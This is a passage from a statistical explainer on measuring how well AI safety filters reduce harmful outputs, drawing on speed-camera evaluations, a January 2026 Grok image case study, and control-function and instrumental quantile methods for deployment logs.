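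One British evaluation counted collisions on a whole road network instead of only at camera sites, which is similar to keeping all the cells. In West London, 21 speed cameras began operating on main roads in October 1992, and researchers used the rest of London for comparison. Allsop estimates that the cameras reduced fatal and serious collisions on West London's main roads by about 6.4%, after subtracting the effect of red-light cameras and an apparent increase on smaller roads. Selection does not bias this figure, because lucky and unlucky sites balance out across the network. The percentage is smaller than estimates from camera sites alone, partly because most of the network had no camera.

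### The empirical Bayes correction

The usual correction in road safety is the empirical Bayes method, which estimates how many accidents a site would have had in a typical period. Linda Mountain, who led the Liverpool research, explained in 2008 that researchers had avoided control groups because they would mean leaving dangerous sites without cameras. Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004), in *Costing lives or saving lives*, applied the method to 62 fixed cameras on British roads with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. It has five steps:

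1. Predict the site's accidents from a model of similar roads, using its traffic, length and number of minor junctions. Call the prediction $\hat\mu$.
2. Bring the prediction up to date. The model used data from 1980 to 1991, and risk had since fallen by about 2% a year.
3. Average the prediction with the number of accidents recorded before the camera, $X$:

$$\hat M = \alpha\hat\mu + (1-\alpha)X, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + \hat\mu/K}.$$

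4. Multiply $\hat M$ by the national change in accidents between the two periods. This gives the number to expect without a camera.
5. Compare that with the number recorded after the camera went in.

$K$ measures how alike similar roads are. When $K$ is high, the model captures most of the real differences between roads, so the prediction gets more weight. For main roads in the study, $K$ was 1.9.

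Suppose the model predicts 2 accidents at a site but 6 were recorded. Then $\alpha$ is 0.49 and $\hat M$ is about 4. If the site has 4 accidents after the camera is installed and the national total has not changed, the raw figures show a 33% fall, but the corrected estimate of the fall is close to zero.

Mountain and colleagues found that injury accidents within 500 metres of the 62 cameras had fallen by 26%, and they attributed a 25% fall to the cameras. A fifth of that effect came from drivers taking other routes, where accidents may have increased. Fatal and serious accidents had fallen by 34%, but the corrected effect was an 11% fall, with a 95% confidence interval from a 26% fall to a 9% rise.

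The method depends on finding roads that are truly similar to the camera sites. Police and engineers had chosen those sites partly because of their history of speed-related collisions, but the prediction model left that history out. Allsop therefore thinks the typical collision rate at these sites was probably higher than the model predicted. If so, the method overcorrected for regression to the mean and made the cameras look less effective than they were.

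Deployment logs have the same weakness. Empirical Bayes can correct for selection on the recorded harm rate, but not on information missing from the log. For example, a developer might apply a safeguard to a cell because support staff have noticed more users in crisis, before the increase shows up in the recorded harm rate. If that trend continues, harm without the safeguard would be higher than the correction predicts, and the safeguard will look less effective than it is.

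The road-safety version also assumes that a site's underlying risk stays the same from one period to the next, apart from the general trend, so it corrects only for counting noise. If both numbers in the example above were ten times larger, the prediction would be 20, the record would be 60, and $\hat M$ would be 56.5, which is a very small correction. That makes sense for a road, whose layout rarely changes. A chatbot product with thousands of harmful outputs has almost no counting noise, but its rate can still surge for a week when an evasion trick spreads. The method would treat nearly all of that surge as permanent.

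An analyst can avoid this by using cells without the safeguard to measure how much of a cell's excess persists from week to week. In the first example, 36% persists. The correction would predict an average of 1.32 for the covered cells in week 2, so the analyst would correctly find that the useless filter had no effect.

Pulling every cell towards the mean corrects the average but not the tail, because it makes the estimates less spread out than the true levels. In the example, the 0.99 quantile of the cells' usual levels is 50 per 100,000, while the 0.99 quantile of the corrected estimates is 26.

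Using a different baseline is simpler. Transport Scotland recommends measuring the "before" rate after officials have decided to install a camera but before it starts operating, though it notes that this is rarely possible. A developer that announces a safeguard a month before launch would have such a period, although four weeks may not be enough for the spike to pass. Another option is to use the years before the spike as the baseline. Maher warns that analysts often don't know which years officials used to choose the sites, and that a wrong guess leaves part of the spike in the baseline. For London he had to go back five years, and with that baseline he found no significant effect of the cameras.

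### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. On 31 December Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, posted a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from Grok's X account in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many.

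On 8 January X limited image creation by the Grok account to users who pay for some premium features, and the number of images dropped substantially. On 14 January (Desmarais, *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*), X announced that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Neither limit applied to Grok's separate app or website.

Several other things changed over the same weeks:

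- Grok had gained a one-click tool for editing images, which Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) links to the surge.
- Musk's posts drew attention to the feature.
- X's head of product reported on 6 January that traffic over four days had produced the site's highest engagement ever.
- Victims protested publicly, and governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations.
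- The 8 January limit changed who could make images, as well as how many they made.

Some of the fall, though nobody knows how much, would probably have happened without any limits, because fads fade and public anger may have put some users off. The limits did have some direct effect. Conger and colleagues found that after the second one, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still made images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. But this doesn't show how many users would have kept making such requests without the limit.

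The counts also measure how many images were made, not the share that were harmful. Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, using a broader definition that included men and children, put the sexualised share at about 65%. Neither estimate has an equivalent for the nine days before 31 December, so the harmful share could have risen, fallen or stayed the same as the total grew.

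Grok's app and website, which X's limits did not cover, are a poor comparison group for X. Grok posted its images publicly on X, where other users could see them and copy the idea, but made them in private on the app and website. Those services may therefore never have had the same surge. Users could also move to them once X imposed limits. Desmarais reports that the non-profit AI Forensics examined 2,000 Grok conversations on 19 January and found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Without a similar check from before the limits, this finding cannot show whether users had moved. If they had, comparing X with the app would count the same users twice, once as a fall on X and once as a rise on the app.

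Pressure on Musk's companies has continued. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reported in November that two Democratic attorneys general were suing several of the companies over the images. Any change to Grok since January may therefore also have been a response to events.

### When the response comes within days

The problem remains when many incidents are studied together. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tested 17 events involving autonomous vehicles, including fatal crashes, new regulations and company decisions. It compared the level of reported incidents in the six months before and after each event. After correcting for multiple tests, it found no statistically significant change following any of them. Of the eight events that should have reduced risk, four were followed by a rise in reported incidents.

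This is weak evidence that the interventions failed. The data come from news reports and contain only 75 incidents in 128 months, with none in 57% of the months, so a test could detect only a very large effect. News coverage can also hide a real effect. After the driverless-taxi company Cruise paused its operations in October 2023, the news-based measure rose by 0.37 standard deviations, even though collision reports that companies must file with California's vehicle agency show Cruise's collisions falling from between six and eight a month to almost none.

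The same study tested 22 events related to deepfakes, using three-month windows, and found some significant changes. Its risk measure fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok updated its policy in August 2020. The measure was close to average before the update, so regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the fall. However, one of the study's analyses dates the start of a 15-month low to July 2020, a month before the update, and attributes the low to the COVID period. The measure rose by 1.77 standard deviations after Facebook launched a contest to detect deepfakes in December 2019. The study suggests that the contest led people to discover more deepfakes. But the measure had been 1.42 standard deviations below average before the contest, so some rise was likely anyway.

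The timing problem is clearest in Uber's case. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the company suspended testing within nine days. Because the study uses monthly data, the crash and the suspension share the same six months before and after, so both get the same estimate, a fall of 0.68 standard deviations. If that estimate were read as an effect, the fatal crash would appear to have made the roads safer.

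## How does a control function separate the intervention from the incident that prompted it?

Uber's suspension followed the fatal crash so closely that monthly data cannot separate their effects. Separating an intervention from an incident is easier when similar incidents lead to different amounts of protection for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when an app store delays a safeguard in some regions. Regions under the same pressure then have different exposure, meaning how much traffic the safeguard covers or how strictly it works. A control function uses such differences across a whole log. It estimates the hidden pressure on each cell, then compares cells under equal pressure.

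### A filter that worsens the tail

Imagine a developer that can set a filter's strictness separately in every cell. Strictness, $D$, is the exposure, on a scale where 0 is the average setting. It is the sum of two things:

$$D = W + Z.$$

$W$ is the pressure on the developer from events that the log does not record, such as journalists' questions. $Z$ is the instrument, here the speed with which an app store approves stricter versions. The riskiness of a cell's conversations also has two parts:

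$$U = 0.6W + 0.8E.$$

Pressure appears in both equations because the events that alarm the developer also make harmful conversations more likely. $E$ stands for every other cause of harm. $W$, $Z$ and $E$ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, so $U$ does too. The log10 harm rate is

$$Y = 1 - 0.2D + (0.5 + 0.1D)\,U.$$

If every cell had strictness 0, $Y$ would have a median of 1, or 10 harmful outputs per 100,000, and a standard deviation of 0.5. If every cell had strictness 1, the median would fall to 0.8, a 37% cut in the rate of harmful outputs, but the standard deviation would rise to 0.6. (A stricter filter could widen the spread if it led determined users to share ways around it.) The 0.99 quantile of a normal distribution is 2.326 standard deviations above the median, so it would rise from 2.163 to 2.196. The filter would therefore reduce the rate in most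 cells but raise its 0.99 quantile by 0.03 log10 units, or about 8%.

A simple comparison of cells at strictness 1 with cells at strictness 0 would instead give a change of −0.02 at the median and +0.19 at the 0.99 quantile. The filter would seem to do almost nothing in a typical cell and to raise the worst rates by 55%. On average, half of a cell's strictness comes from pressure, so $W$ averages 0.5 and $U$ averages 0.3 in cells at strictness 1, while both average zero in cells at strictness 0. The extra riskiness adds $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$ to the log harm rate, which hides nearly all of the filter's benefit.

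### How exposure reveals hidden pressure

Econometricians call the general form of this example a triangular model:

$$Y = g(D, \varepsilon), \qquad D = h(Z, \eta).$$

Here $\eta$ is the hidden cause of exposure ($W$ in the example) and $\varepsilon$ contains the hidden causes of harm ($U$). The model is triangular because exposure affects harm but harm does not affect exposure. The instrument must be jointly independent of $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$, and $h$ must increase with $\eta$, so that more pressure always brings more exposure at a given value of the instrument. Beyond these two conditions, $g$ and $h$ can have any shape, and $\varepsilon$ can contain any number of causes.

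Imbens and Newey (2009), in *Identification and Estimation of Triangular Simultaneous Equations Models Without Additivity*, proved that a cell's rank in exposure can stand in for $\eta$. To find the rank, take all the cells with the same instrument value and sort them by exposure. The control variable, $V$, is the share of these cells that have no more exposure than the cell in question:

$$V = F(D \mid Z).$$

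Every cell in the group has the same $Z$, so only $\eta$ can make one cell's exposure higher than another's. Sorting by exposure therefore also sorts by $\eta$. If $\eta'$ is the hidden cause in a randomly chosen cell, then for any given $Z$

$$V = P\big(h(Z,\eta') \le h(Z,\eta)\big) = P(\eta' \le \eta).$$

Three cells from the example show how the ranks work.

| Cell | Approval speed $Z$ | Strictness $D$ | Hidden pressure $W$ | Control variable $V$ |
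|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| L | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

An analyst can see $Z$ and $D$ and calculate $V$ from them. Cells K and L have equally strict filters, but K's is strict because of pressure and L's because of quick approval. Cells L and M were under equal pressure and differ in strictness only because of the app store, so the analyst compares those two.

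The comparison is fair because exposure is independent of $\varepsilon$, the hidden causes of harm, once $V$ is fixed. Fixing $V$ fixes $\eta$, so $D = h(Z, \eta)$ can then vary only through $Z$. Since $Z$ is independent of the pair $(\varepsilon, \eta)$, it is also independent of $\varepsilon$ among cells with the same $\eta$.

Holding $V$ fixed also deals with regression to the mean. Suppose a developer sets the strictness of a useless filter based on last week's harm rate plus chance variation from the app store. Cells with the same $V$ had the same spike, so on average their rates fall back by the same amount at every strictness, and the analyst correctly finds no effect. If the log contains last week's rate, the analyst could hold that rate fixed instead. The control variable is useful when the developer reacted to something the log doesn't record.

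Other control-function methods replace the rank with a residual, which is a cell's exposure minus the exposure that the instrument predicts. That works in the example, where $D - Z = W$. Lee's 2007 method for quantiles also assumes that exposure is the predicted value plus the hidden cause. Kasy points out in *Identification in Triangular Systems Using Control Functions* (2011) that this assumption fails if the spread of exposure varies. A residual of 1 would then mean strong pressure in a region where strictness hardly varies and mild pressure in one where it varies widely.

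*Quantile Regression with Censoring and Endogeneity* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kowalski, 2011) compares ranks with residuals on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 observations each. When the spread of exposure was constant, the two performed about equally well. When it varied with a recorded characteristic, ranks from quantile regression gave better estimates than residuals at every quantile. The simulation favoured these ranks because the exposure data followed exactly the kind of model that quantile regression assumes. Ranks from a series of probit models, which did not match the data, still did better than residuals.

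### From equal pressure to the whole distribution

The aim is to find how harm rates would be distributed if every cell had exposure $d$. Cells with rank $v$ that actually have exposure $d$ show how all cells with rank $v$ would fare at that exposure. Because $V$ is a rank, it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging over it gives

$$F_{Y_d}(y) = \int_0^1 F(y \mid D = d, V = v)\,dv.$$

Inverting this function gives any quantile of the harm rate at exposure $d$, and so the quantile treatment effect between any two exposures.

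The simple comparison also averages $F(y \mid D = d, V = v)$, but it weights each $v$ by how common it is among cells with exposure $d$. In the example, $W$ has mean $d/2$ and variance $1/2$ among those cells. The control function weights each $v$ by how common it is across all cells, where $W$ has mean 0 and variance 1.

The result is easy to check. Among cells with strictness $d$ and pressure $w$, the log harm rate is normal with mean $1 - 0.2d + 0.6w(0.5 + 0.1d)$ and standard deviation $0.8(0.5 + 0.1d)$. Averaging over all values of $W$ gives a normal distribution with mean $1 - 0.2d$ and variance

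$$(0.5 + 0.1d)^2\,(0.6^2 + 0.8^2) = (0.5 + 0.1d)^2.$$

As before, the standard deviation is 0.5 at strictness 0 and 0.6 at strictness 1, and the effects are −0.20 at the median and +0.03 at the 0.99 quantile.

The change in weights has a large effect in the tail. If every cell had strictness 0, 1% of them would have more than 146 harmful outputs per 100,000. Among the cells that actually have strictness 0, only 0.5% exceed that rate, because cells under heavy pressure seldom keep such a lenient filter. The observed rates therefore understate the unfiltered tail and make the filter look less effective than it is.

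This argument does not require cells to keep their places in the harm ranking. Instrumental quantile methods restrict those rankings but place fewer restrictions on how exposure comes about. Chernozhukov and Hansen explain that neither kind of model is a special case of the other.

### Estimating the effect

Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and colleagues (2017), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Structural Functions in Nonseparable Triangular Models*, turn the formula into an estimator built from standard regressions. On a deployment log it would work as follows:

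1. **Estimate $V$ for every cell.** Use quantile regression to predict many quantiles of exposure from the instrument. A cell's $V$ is the share of predicted quantiles that are no higher than its actual exposure. A series of logit models, each predicting whether exposure is below a certain value, does the same job.
2. **Model harm given exposure and $V$.** For each of many harm levels $y$, fit a logit or probit model for whether a cell's log rate is at or below $y$:

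$$F(y \mid D, V) = \Gamma\big(\beta_1(y) + \beta_2(y)D + \beta_3(y)\Phi^{-1}(V) + \beta_4(y)D\,\Phi^{-1}(V)\big).$$

3. **Average over $V$.** Set exposure to $d$ in the fitted model for every cell, keep each cell's own $V$, and average the predictions across all cells.
4. **Invert.** Find the harm level at which the average reaches 0.99. Repeat for the other exposure and subtract.
5. **Bootstrap every step.** Give each cell a random weight, rerun steps 1 to 4 with those weights, and repeat many times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty, including the error from estimating $V$.

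In the formula, $\Gamma$ is the logistic or normal distribution function. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rank to the standard normal scale, so a $V$ of 0.84 becomes about 1. Both models can include recorded characteristics such as the week, language or mix of topics.

The last term lets the effect of exposure depend on hidden pressure. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that researchers more often start without such a term, but leaving it out can be costly in the tail. They also give a version that models the quantiles of $Y$ with the same four terms, and this version fits the worked example exactly:

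$$Q_Y(u \mid D, V) = 1 + 0.4z_u + (-0.2 + 0.08z_u)D + 0.3\,\Phi^{-1}(V) + 0.06D\,\Phi^{-1}(V),$$

where $z_u$ is the $u$ quantile of a standard normal distribution. If the 0.06 were zero and the other numbers stayed the same, the effect at the 0.99 quantile would be −0.05 instead of +0.03. An analyst who dropped the term could therefore conclude that a filter reduces the worst rates when it raises them.

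Four terms may still be too few, and an analyst can add more to capture curvature. Methods by Chesher and Jun do not restrict the role of $V$, but their estimates converge more slowly, so they need more data.

The statistical theory assumes that observations are independent, but successive weeks of one product are not, since a trick for evading the filter may circulate for a month. It would be safer to draw one bootstrap weight for each product and use it for all of that product's weeks. The uncertainty then depends more on the number of products than on the number of cells, and a developer may have thousands of cells but only a few dozen products.

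### The effect at a fixed $V$ is not the effect on the tail

Quantile regression software prints a coefficient for exposure at each quantile. The coefficient at 0.99 describes the worst 1% of cells among those under the same pressure, so it would be a mistake to report it as the effect on the tail of all cells. A cell under low pressure can be in that worst 1% and still have an ordinary harm rate overall.

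Chernozhukov and Hansen similarly warn that someone at the 30th percentile of earnings among people with 20 years of schooling may still earn more than the population median.

In the worked example, the effect of raising strictness from 0 to 1 at a fixed pressure $w$ is $-0.2 + 0.06w + 0.08z_u$. The table compares this effect at average pressure ($w = 0$, or $V = 0.5$) with the effect on all cells.

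| Quantile | True effect on all cells | Simple comparison | Effect with $V$ held at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.02 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | −0.07 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.99 | +0.03 | +0.19 | −0.01 |

*Change in log10 harm rate when strictness rises from 0 to 1.*

At the 0.99 quantile, the effect with $V$ held fixed has the wrong sign. It varies across cells, reaching +0.11 where $w = 2$, but averaging it over all levels of pressure gives −0.01 again. The analyst has to average the distributions before finding the quantile.

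Published results often describe effects at a fixed $V$. Chernozhukov and colleagues studied how spending on alcohol changes with a household's total budget, using data on 1,655 British couples from 1995. The same hidden preferences may affect both budgets and alcohol spending, so the researchers used the earnings of the head of the household as an instrument. Alcohol's share of spending rose with the budget at low quantiles and fell at high quantiles. An ordinary model for the average did not show this reversal. But the reported figures average the effects at fixed values of $V$, so they do not show how a larger budget would change the top of the overall distribution.

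### Cells at the floor

In that study, 16% of the families reported no spending on alcohol, so the method also had to handle zeros. Similarly, a cell with no harmful outputs in a deployment log gets the lowest rate that the $(K + \tfrac{1}{2})/(N + 1)$ rule can give for its traffic.

The estimator that Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kowalski built for such data assumes that each cell has an underlying log rate and that the recorded value is the higher of this rate and the floor. After estimating $V$, it uses a logit or probit model to predict each cell's chance of being above the floor. It keeps the cells where that chance is high enough that the quantile of interest is also above the floor, and runs a quantile regression on them. It then uses the results to select cells more accurately, and runs a second quantile regression on the revised set to get the final estimate.

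The floor affects the tail estimate less than the median estimate. A cell needs more than a 50% chance of recording some harm to contribute to the median estimate, but only slightly more than a 1% chance to contribute to the estimate at the 0.99 quantile.

Wang (2026) argues in *Distributional Effects in Censored Quantile Regressions with Endogeneity and Heteroskedasticity* that this estimator fails when the spread of the underlying outcome varies, because the model that chooses the cells breaks down. According to the original paper, this model need not be correct as long as it finds a suitable subset, but the paper's simulations varied the spread of exposure and kept the spread of the outcome constant. The objection applies to the worked example because the spread of harm there grows with strictness.

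Wang's method starts at a quantile high enough that the floor affects no cell, then moves to lower quantiles, using the results at each one to choose the cells for the next. A developer interested only in the 0.99 quantile could stop after the first step if that quantile were above the floor in every cell. Wang's main version leaves out the interaction between exposure and $V$, but an extension allows for it.

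Both methods are poorly suited to small counts because they treat a zero as a sign that the underlying rate is below the floor, although a zero can also be due to chance. The 2011 estimator also assumes that the floor is independent of the hidden causes of exposure and harm. This may not hold in a log, where the floor depends on traffic, because an incident that puts pressure on the developer may also bring more users.

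The logit models in the five-step estimator avoid these assumptions because they treat zero as a possible outcome. They are the better choice for a log with many empty cells, though they do not remove counting noise.

### Does exposure vary by degrees?

$V$ ranks cells properly only if exposure varies continuously. The share of traffic behind a filter can vary this way, as can the score above which the filter blocks a reply. A start date also works if the analyst treats each product in each region as one observation and counts its days of coverage in a fixed period, such as the four weeks after an incident. An on/off intervention shows only whether pressure was high enough to switch it on, so it needs different methods.

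In real data, many exposures tend to be at the ends of the scale. Suppose 30% of the cells with a given approval speed have the filter on all their traffic. Their ranks in hidden pressure lie between 0.7 and 1, but $F(D \mid Z)$ equals 1 for all of them. In the worked example, cells with $V$ above 0.7 would make up about 90% of the cells above the 0.99 quantile, so nearly all of the tail would have the same value of the control variable. *Set-Valued Control Functions* (2024) is based on the idea of recording the range of possible ranks instead of a single number.

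Thresholds are more promising than traffic shares here, because a developer can nearly always make a filter slightly stricter or more lenient. But they help only if the developer uses many settings. If every filter in the log has one of three standard settings, the problem is the same as with an on/off switch.

### Does one hidden cause set exposure?

The triangular model allows only one hidden cause of exposure, but a rollout could depend on both public outcry and whether the engineers are ready. This is not a problem if the two add up. With $D = Z + W + R$, where $W$ is outcry and $R$ is readiness, the sum $W + R$ acts as a single cause and $V$ gives its rank, even though only $W$ affects harm.

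The trouble starts when readiness changes how a cell responds to the instrument. Quick approval by the app store does nothing for a team that has no update to submit. In that case exposure might follow

$$D = W + (1 + 0.5R)Z,$$

and two cells with the same $Z$ and $D$ could have got there through quite different combinations of outcry and readiness.

Kasy works out what happens to $V$ in models like this one. Let $R$ be another independent standard normal variable and keep $U = 0.6W + 0.8E$. The average riskiness of cells with control variable $V$ and approval speed $Z$ is then

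$$E[U \mid V, Z] = \frac{0.6\,\Phi^{-1}(V)}{\sqrt{1 + 0.25Z^2}}.$$

If $V$ fully controlled for pressure, average pressure among cells with the same $V$ would not depend on $Z$. But for cells with a $V$ of 0.84, average pressure is 0.60 when approval speed is average ($Z = 0$) and 0.42 when approval is very quick ($Z = 2$). Cells with quick approval also tend to have stricter filters, so an analyst comparing cells with this $V$ would credit the filter with a reduction in harm that came from lower pressure. For cells with a $V$ of 0.16, the error has the opposite sign.

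A different formula for $V$ would not help. Kasy proves that, in general, no control function that can be inverted in the instrument works for this kind of model, and concludes that the conditions under which one would work are hard to justify in most applications.

The proof also suggests a practical question about a log. Given a cell's approval speed and strictness, could someone who knows how the developer works predict exactly how strict the filter would have been at a different approval speed? They could if there is a single hidden cause, but not in the readiness example, where the prediction depends on $R$.

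A developer might pass this test if an automatic rule set each filter's strictness from one risk score. But if the developer saved the score, an analyst could adjust for it directly and would not need the control variable. The method is most useful when a single score determined the filters' strictness and nobody saved it, which is probably rare. Rollouts that executives, lawyers and engineers negotiate after an incident are likely to have several hidden causes.

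More pressure must also always change exposure in the same direction. After a serious incident, a developer might withdraw an update to rewrite it, which would leave the cells under the most pressure with the least protection for a few weeks. $V$ would then rank those cells as if they had been under little pressure.

### When the instrument changes only the spread of exposure

An instrument does not have to change average exposure. Suppose local staff in some regions may adjust a filter twice as much as staff elsewhere, in either direction, so that strictness is $D = 2W$ in those regions and $D = W$ in the others. Average strictness is the same in both groups, but a control function can still use the difference between them, because two cells under equal pressure, one from each group, will have different strictness unless $W$ is zero.

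*Distributional Instruments* (Cherodian and Tchuente, 2026) proposes quantile least squares for instruments that mainly affect the spread of exposure. The method estimates many quantiles of exposure at each value of the instrument, finds the combination that best predicts exposure, and uses this prediction in an ordinary linear instrumental-variable regression. The paper applies it to a US drug-insurance reform that mainly reduced the risk of very large medical bills.

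If average exposure is the same at every value of the instrument, no function of the instrument can be correlated with exposure. The prediction depends only on the instrument, so Cherodian and Tchuente cannot be right that it remains a relevant instrument in this case. The method can still help when average exposure changes with the instrument along a curve that a straight-line regression would miss.

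Quantile least squares also estimates an average effect, not the effect on quantiles of harm. In the worked example, it would give −0.20, which would not show the rise in the tail.

### Do the worst cells ever have low exposure?

Averaging over $V$ requires cells at exposure $d$ for every value of $V$, a condition that econometricians call full support. *Identification of treatment effects under limited exogenous variation* (2025) notes that the condition often fails in practice, and gives Imbens and Newey's own study of household spending as an example. The condition cannot hold when exposure is continuous and the instrument is discrete. If the app store had only two approval speeds, $Z = -1$ and $Z = 1$, every cell at strictness 0 would have a $W$ of 1 or −1, and therefore a $V$ of 0.84 or 0.16.

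The four-term formula in the five-step estimator avoids this problem. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and colleagues prove that it requires only some variation in $V$ at each exposure, which even an instrument with two values can provide. The formula fills in the missing values of $V$ with a straight line. This may be adequate for the median, but cells above the 0.99 quantile have an average $W$ of 1.6, so the estimate for the tail depends on extending the line beyond the data.

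Even with a continuous instrument, the cells that matter most are rare. In the worked example, $W$ is above 2 in 2.3% of all cells but in only 0.23% of cells at strictness 0.

Incident response makes this worse. Suppose the developer never uses strictness 0, the lenient filter, in the tenth of cells under the greatest pressure. Nobody can then observe those cells' harm rates at strictness 0, even though they would have made up about 65% of the cells above the 0.99 quantile. Imbens and Newey derive bounds by allowing the missing outcomes to take any value. In the example, the bounds put the median harm rate at strictness 0 between 7.6 and 10.3 per 100,000, a fairly narrow range that includes the true value of 10. For the 0.99 quantile, the lower bound is about 100 per 100,000, and the upper bound is every output being harmful.

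The four-term formula would give a single number, 146 per 100,000, which is correct in this example. But if riskiness rose twice as fast with pressure in the top tenth of cells as it does elsewhere, the true 0.99 quantile at strictness 0 would be about 200 per 100,000, and this could not be detected from the cells at strictness 0.

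## How do instrumental quantile methods treat an intervention that is either on or off?

Many interventions are either on or off. For example, a developer restricts a feature in a region or leaves it alone, and ships a retrained model or keeps the old one.

Suppose a filter ships in an app update, and the app store approves updates quickly in half the regions and slowly in the rest, for reasons unrelated to harm. The filter is on in 80% of cells with quick approval and 30% of cells with slow approval. The control variable equals 1 for every cell with the filter on, so it cannot be used to rank those cells by hidden pressure.

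The two coverage rates divide the cells into three groups. About 30% would have the filter whether approval is quick or slow (always-covered cells), 20% would not have it in either case (never-covered cells), and the other 50% would have it only if approval is quick (compliers). Nobody can tell whether a particular covered cell with quick approval is a complier or always covered, but we can work out from the log how compliers fare as a group.

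| Share of cells | Quick approval | Slow approval |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on | 80% | 30% |
| Filter on, harm rate above 100 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Filter off, harm rate above 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Filter on, harm rate above 60 | 4.4% | 2.4% |

*Invented figures. Harm rates are per 100,000 messages.*

### The effect on compliers

*Instrumental Variables Estimates of the Effect of Subsidized Training* (Abadie, Angrist and Imbens, 2002) developed a way to estimate quantile effects for compliers and used it to study how job training changed the distribution of earnings. On a deployment log, approval speed must meet the same conditions as for the control function, so it must be unrelated to the hidden causes of both harm and coverage. Quick approval must also never remove the filter from a cell that would have had it under slow approval.

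Under slow approval, the only cells with the filter are the always-covered ones. Under quick approval, compliers have it too. Since approval speed is unrelated to harm, always-covered cells have the same distribution of harm rates at both speeds, so subtracting one column of the table from the other removes them:

$$P(Y_1 > y \mid \text{complier}) = \frac{P(Y>y, D=1 \mid Z=1) - P(Y>y, D=1 \mid Z=0)}{P(D=1 \mid Z=1) - P(D=1 \mid Z=0)}.$$

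Here $D$ is 1 if the filter is on, and $Z$ is 1 if approval is quick. For a harm rate of 100, this gives $(0.012 - 0.007)/(0.8 - 0.3) = 1\%$. The same subtraction works for cells without the filter, except that these include compliers only when approval is slow:

$$P(Y_0 > y \mid \text{complier}) = \frac{0.030 - 0.010}{0.8 - 0.3} = 4\%.$$

The filter therefore lowers the share of compliers above 100 from 4% to 1%. Repeating the calculation at other harm rates gives both distributions. With the filter on, 4% of compliers are above 60, so the 0.96 quantile among compliers falls by 40%, from 100 to 60.

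These estimates need many cells. With 1,000 independent cells, half at each approval speed, the 1% figure comes from comparing about six cells with three or four. The fall of three percentage points would have a standard error of about 2.1 points.

When approval speed depends on recorded characteristics, such as a region's main language, simple subtraction no longer works. Abadie and colleagues instead give each cell a weight,

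$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D(1-Z)}{1-\pi} - \frac{(1-D)Z}{\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of quick approval for cells with the same characteristics. Every complier has a weight of 1. If $\pi$ is 0.5, an always-covered cell has a weight of 1 under quick approval and −1 under slow approval, so these cells cancel out on average, and so do the never-covered ones. A quantile regression with these weights describes only the compliers. Negative weights make the regression hard to solve, so the method first replaces each weight with its estimated average among cells with the same exposure, harm rate and characteristics. What remains is a convex linear programme, which standard software can solve.

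### Cells that an incident would have covered anyway

The cells that matter most may not be compliers. When an incident is serious enough, a developer can avoid the app store's queue by changing the filter on its own servers. The cells involved in the incident then get the filter however slow approval is, so the subtraction removes them.

In the example, always-covered cells are 30% of all cells, and 2.3% of them are above 100 with the filter on (0.7% of all cells). Nobody observes them with the filter off, but suppose 20% of them would then be above 100. Without the filter, 9% of all cells would be above 100 (6% always-covered, 2% compliers and 1% never-covered). The estimate for compliers would be correct, but it would describe less than a quarter of the cells above 100.

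We cannot confirm or rule out the 20% from the log. The total could be anywhere from 3%, if no always-covered cell would be above 100 without the filter, to 33%, if all of them would be. Han and Xu similarly criticize complier effects in general because compliers may not be the group a policy maker cares about.

Sometimes the cells whose coverage depends on rollout speed are the ones of interest, as when a developer is deciding whether to push future filters out faster. The problem also disappears if no cell can get the filter before the app store approves it. During the week when some regions have the update and others are still waiting, coverage in the waiting regions would be zero, so no cells would be always covered. A developer that promised never to bypass the queue would make its log much more informative, but that promise would be hard to keep during a crisis.

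### Filling in the missing cells

Chernozhukov and Hansen's model, from 2005, estimates the effect on all cells, including the always-covered ones. It does this by restricting how the filter can change a cell's place in the harm ranking. Let $q(d,t) = F_d^{-1}(t)$ be the $t$ quantile of the log harm rate $Y_d$, where $d$ is 1 with the filter on and 0 with it off. Let $U_d$ be a cell's rank in that distribution, so that $Y_d = q(d, U_d)$. Let $\nu$ stand for everything besides approval speed that influences whether the filter is on. The model has two main conditions:

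- **Independence:** the ranks $U_0$ and $U_1$ are each independent of the instrument $Z$.
- **Rank similarity:** among cells with the same $Z$ and $\nu$, $U_0$ and $U_1$ have the same distribution.

The simplest way to satisfy the second condition is rank invariance, $U_0 = U_1$, which means that every cell has the same rank with and without the intervention. Rank similarity also allows a cell's rank to change by chance. In Chernozhukov and Hansen's account, whoever decides on the intervention may know a cell's usual rank, and even how much ranks tend to change, but not whether that cell's rank will rise or fall.

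These conditions lead to an equation that an analyst can check against the log:

1. If harm rates are continuous, $Y \le q(D,t)$ exactly when $U_D \le t$.
2. Among cells with the same $Z$ and $\nu$, $D$ takes a single value. By rank similarity, the probability that $U_D \le t$ therefore equals the probability that $U_0 \le t$.
3. Averaging over $\nu$ gives $P(U_0 \le t \mid Z)$.
4. $U_0$ is independent of $Z$ and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so this probability is $t$.

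The result is

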